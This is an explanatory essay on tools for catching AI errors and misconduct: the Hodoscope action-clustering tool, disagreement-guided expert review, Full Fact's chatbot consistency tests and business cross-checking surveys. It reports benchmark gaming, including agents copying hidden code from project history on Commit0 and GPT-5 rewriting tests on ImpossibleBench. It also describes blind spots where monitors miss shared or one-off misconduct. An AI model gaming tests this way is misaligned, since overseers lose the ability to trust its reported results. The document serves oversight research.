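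A reviewer can explore the map freely or follow a ranked list. To build the list, the software repeatedly picks the action with the highest score, which is the action's weight multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already chosen. The weight runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the density difference. For example, an action with a weight of 0.2 at a distance of 2 scores 0.4, so it comes before one with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.1, which scores 0.1. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to read many similar actions before seeing a different one.

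### A flaw in a coding benchmark

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes code from software libraries and asks agents to write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared the records of 15 models and noticed an area of the map where MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually active. The actions there were searches of the project's history, which still contained the original code. The agent was finding the removed code and copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers fixed it, the scores of five models fell:

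| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks, and MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to three. Its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which would be expected if it now had to write the code itself. The other four models each solved only two fewer tasks, and ordinary variation between runs could account for some of that drop.

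The two other tests rediscovered known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that can't be passed without cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the solvable originals revealed several ways of cheating, such as rewriting the tests. On SWE-bench, comparing iQuest-Coder with four other models revealed the copying from project histories. Zhong and colleagues report that each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. But they did the reviewing themselves, and two of the three problems were already public, so a reviewer new to a benchmark might need longer.

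### How much reviewing the tool saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote fixed rules for identifying clear misconduct, then recorded how far down the ranked list the first such action appeared. They also removed or replaced parts of the tool to see which ones mattered. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
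| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, cheaper models for steps 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A standard clustering method (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full tool needed 6 to 23 times fewer actions than reading in random order. The random-order results depend on how common the misconduct was: if k of N actions are misconduct, the first one appears on average at position (N + 1)/(k + 1). On Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 searched the history in 163 of its 940 actions, which gives 941/164 ≈ 6, so anyone reading a few of its actions at random would have found the flaw. The tool saved the most work on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of actions matched the rule.

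The second row of the table casts some doubt on the idea behind the tool. In the two tests that compared different models, removing the comparison hardly changed the result, because the copying already formed a dense cluster within the model's own actions. Removing it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, which compared one model on two sets of tasks, and even there the result without the comparison varied widely between runs (62, with a standard deviation of 72). On this evidence, much of the tool's performance comes from grouping similar actions. The case for comparing models is stronger for the map, where the contrast between groups drew attention to MiniMax-M2.5.

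These positions also assume that the reviewer looks at the right group and recognises misconduct on sight. The first assumption matters little, because the top four actions for all 15 models on Commit0 add up to only 60 actions to read. The second is less safe, since a search of a project's history can look innocent to a person as well as to a model.

Running the tool on the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench test cost about $35. The tool's findings can also help a model that acts as a judge, though not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the judge's instructions and tested it on the same benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and GPT-4.1's from 0.68 to 0.71. But for GPT-5.4-mini, a much better judge, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the share of cheating it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues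 suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular tricks.

### Behaviour that every group shares

Hodoscope's comparison fails when all the groups misbehave in the same way. Suppose 17% of one model's actions are searches for the hidden answer. If four of the 14 other models do this equally often and the rest never do, the average for the others is about 5%, and the difference of 12 points is still noticeable. If all 14 do it equally often, the difference is zero. Whatever leads models to share errors could also lead them to share shortcuts. An overseer who suspects that every model takes a shortcut can instead compare tasks where it is available with tasks where it isn't.

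The same problem arises if the overseer treats the most common behaviour within one group as normal. Suppose 60 of 100 agents working on the same task copy the hidden answer. A check for unusual agents would flag the 40 that did the work themselves.

Rare misconduct is also hard to find with this method. If one agent does something harmful once, that action forms no cluster, and a reviewer may never reach it.

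### Directing experts to disputed cases

People can also use disagreement between models to find where their own judgement is most needed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using a project that sorts what tutors say in maths lessons into 30 categories, such as giving a hint, restating what the pupil said, or none of the listed moves. Two education experts had written a *codebook* of definitions and examples for the categories and spent six months improving it.

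He and colleagues went back to the first version of the codebook and gave it to six models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. The disagreement score for a remark is the entropy of the six votes divided by the highest value it can take:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

where p_c is the share of models that chose category c. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if all six differ.

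The experts then gave three kinds of help with the most disputed material, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revised the codebook. To test each version, He and colleagues had the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks, then compared the combined labels with those the experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Model revises it without help | none | 53.1% |
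| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

Labelling 120 disputed remarks, 60 per expert, improved accuracy by 11.5 points and gave a better result than the experts' final codebook. But comparing three hours of expert help with 300 is misleading, because the experts had already spent six months on the project, during which they had discussed and labelled the remarks used in the test. They also did the labelling task last of the three.

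A more serious gap is that no version of the codebook came from experts labelling 120 *randomly chosen* remarks. The study shows that expert labels with reasons are a good way to improve instructions for models, but not how much of the gain came from using disagreement to choose the remarks. Choosing them this way has some indirect support, since the models were least accurate on the categories they disagreed about most, and those categories improved most.

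Having the models settle their disputes without an expert worked badly. In an earlier test, GPT-4o labelled 825 remarks twice, once imitating each of the two experts, and the two sets of labels differed on 110 remarks. Two copies of the model then debated these cases for up to ten rounds. The outcome matched the experts' decision in only 22% of them, and overall accuracy was no higher than that of the better single set of labels. Labels also varied less when one model imitated different people than when different models imitated the same person. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68 to 0.90 in the first case and 0.48 to 0.64 in the second.

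### Errors on cases the models agree about

If experts review only the disputed cases, they miss the errors that all the models share, and such errors were probably common in this project. He and colleagues divided the categories into three equal groups by how much the models disagreed about them. With the first codebook, the group with the least disagreement had an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of a category's remarks that the models found with the share of the models' labels for that category that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

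F1 gives a rough estimate of the number of errors because it was almost equal to accuracy over the whole test (0.536 and 53.4%). If the two were also close within each group, the models made about 730 of their roughly 1,870 errors, or two in five, on the 2,151 remarks in the low-disagreement categories, where disagreement gives the weakest warning. Low disagreement doesn't mean that all six models agreed, so the share of errors on which they all agreed must be smaller, though it could still be large.

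Treating agreement as proof of correctness can also lower accuracy. In another early test, He and colleagues tried to improve the codebook with two automatic methods, using labels the models agreed on instead of expert labels. Accuracy on 586 remarks fell from 55.0% to 48.7% with one method and 51.2% with the other. Mistaken agreement may not fully explain the drop, because revising the codebook from disputed cases without an expert also lowered accuracy, to 51.5%.

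### Chatbots asked the same questions every day

People see inconsistency when they ask a chatbot the same question twice and get different answers. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project that puts the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. The questions range from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Consistency is one of five criteria, along with accuracy, openness about sources, use of current information and civic responsibility.

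Full Fact tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok for ten weeks from mid-July, according to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (TRT Haber). If each chatbot answered all 22 questions every day, the test would have produced about 7,700 answers. Full Fact found that the answers to many of the questions were reliable, and that there were clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases". Without a denominator, that count doesn't show how often answers changed or how often the changed answers were wrong.

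The individual cases are still useful, because different checks would catch them:

- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave 2025 on some days, which was right, and 2022 on others. Asking again on another day could expose this error.
- On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so the figure included one day too many. Most of the other answers were right, so a second chatbot would probably have disagreed.
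- Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to some asylum seekers, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Two chatbots with the same outdated figure would have confirmed each other's mistake.

An earlier Full Fact trial, which found 39 major errors in five months, included a clearer case of models making the same error. Most of the models Full Fact asked wrongly accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some chatbots corrected their errors within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating them.

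Asking a question on different days differs from repeated sampling because, between days, the company may update the model, a web search may return different pages, or the correct answer may change. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, during the test. A chatbot that named Starmer throughout would have been consistent but wrong from then on. TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. For questions like this one, an overseer needs to know when the answer should change.

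A study of ChatGPT by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues comes closer to repeated sampling. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), they asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of more than 700 claims was true or false. About 80% of the answers were right, but for several claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. An even split is the clearest warning that repeating a yes/no question can produce. But an overseer also needs to know how often the model was wrong when all ten answers matched, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy.

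### Firms that check one AI with another

Some businesses already use a second AI as a check, according to a survey of UK business leaders by the market-research company GWI (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). In the survey, 81% of leaders said that AI was an everyday tool for them, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. They reported consequences including delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%).

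These are leaders' own accounts, and GWI sells survey data, which competes to some extent with insights from AI. The 56% is also a share of leaders, not of decisions. A leader who bases 40 major decisions on AI, each with a 2% chance of being misled, has a 55% chance of being misled at least once (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), so the figure is compatible with AI that is usually right. The survey is evidence that cross-checking happens and that leaders worry about errors. It can't show whether cross-checking prevents those errors, because that would require comparing the error rates of firms that cross-check with those of similar firms that don't.

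How well a second chatbot works as a check depends partly on its own error rate. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an audit of seven AI products, conducted for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good using voters' questions. On questions about voting, ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information about one time in ten, Copilot one in four and Claude one in three. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the auditors had partly used a programming interface where some safeguards may have been inactive. The auditors replied that a separate comparison with the web version had given similar results.

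Suppose a user checks ChatGPT's answers about voting against Claude's, and the two models err independently and never give the same wrong answer. At the audit's error rates, they would disagree on 40% of questions, and ChatGPT would be wrong in only a quarter of those disagreements. The user would catch every ChatGPT error but would have to look up about four answers for each error found. If both models relied on the same outdated web page, they would sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the user would miss it.

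### Missing error rates and comparison groups

The voting audit measured errors but not consistency, and Full Fact's cases show inconsistency but not how often it occurs. An overseer needs both the error rate and the inconsistency rate for the same set of answers. In the audit, 13.9% of all answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. If a check caught 80% of such answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, 56% of its warnings would be correct, compared with only 14% when 2% of answers are wrong, as in the earlier calculation.

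Organisations could estimate, with modest effort, what share of errors a check catches in their own work by also reviewing some of the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose a check flags 200 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers find that 60 of the 200 are wrong. They then review 100 of the other 800, chosen at random, and find five errors, which suggests about 40 among all 800. The check has therefore caught roughly 60 of 100 errors. This estimate is rough because the sample contained only five errors, but without the sample the organisation couldn't estimate how many errors the check missed.

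An organisation also needs a comparison group to learn whether a check is worth its cost. It could have a second model check a random half of its tasks, spend the same money on human review of the other half, and count the serious errors that get through in each. The study by He and colleagues needed a similar control, with experts labelling random remarks. For agents, reviewers could take a benchmark whose flaws nobody has yet found and read equal numbers of actions from Hodoscope's list and from a random list, without knowing which list each action came from.
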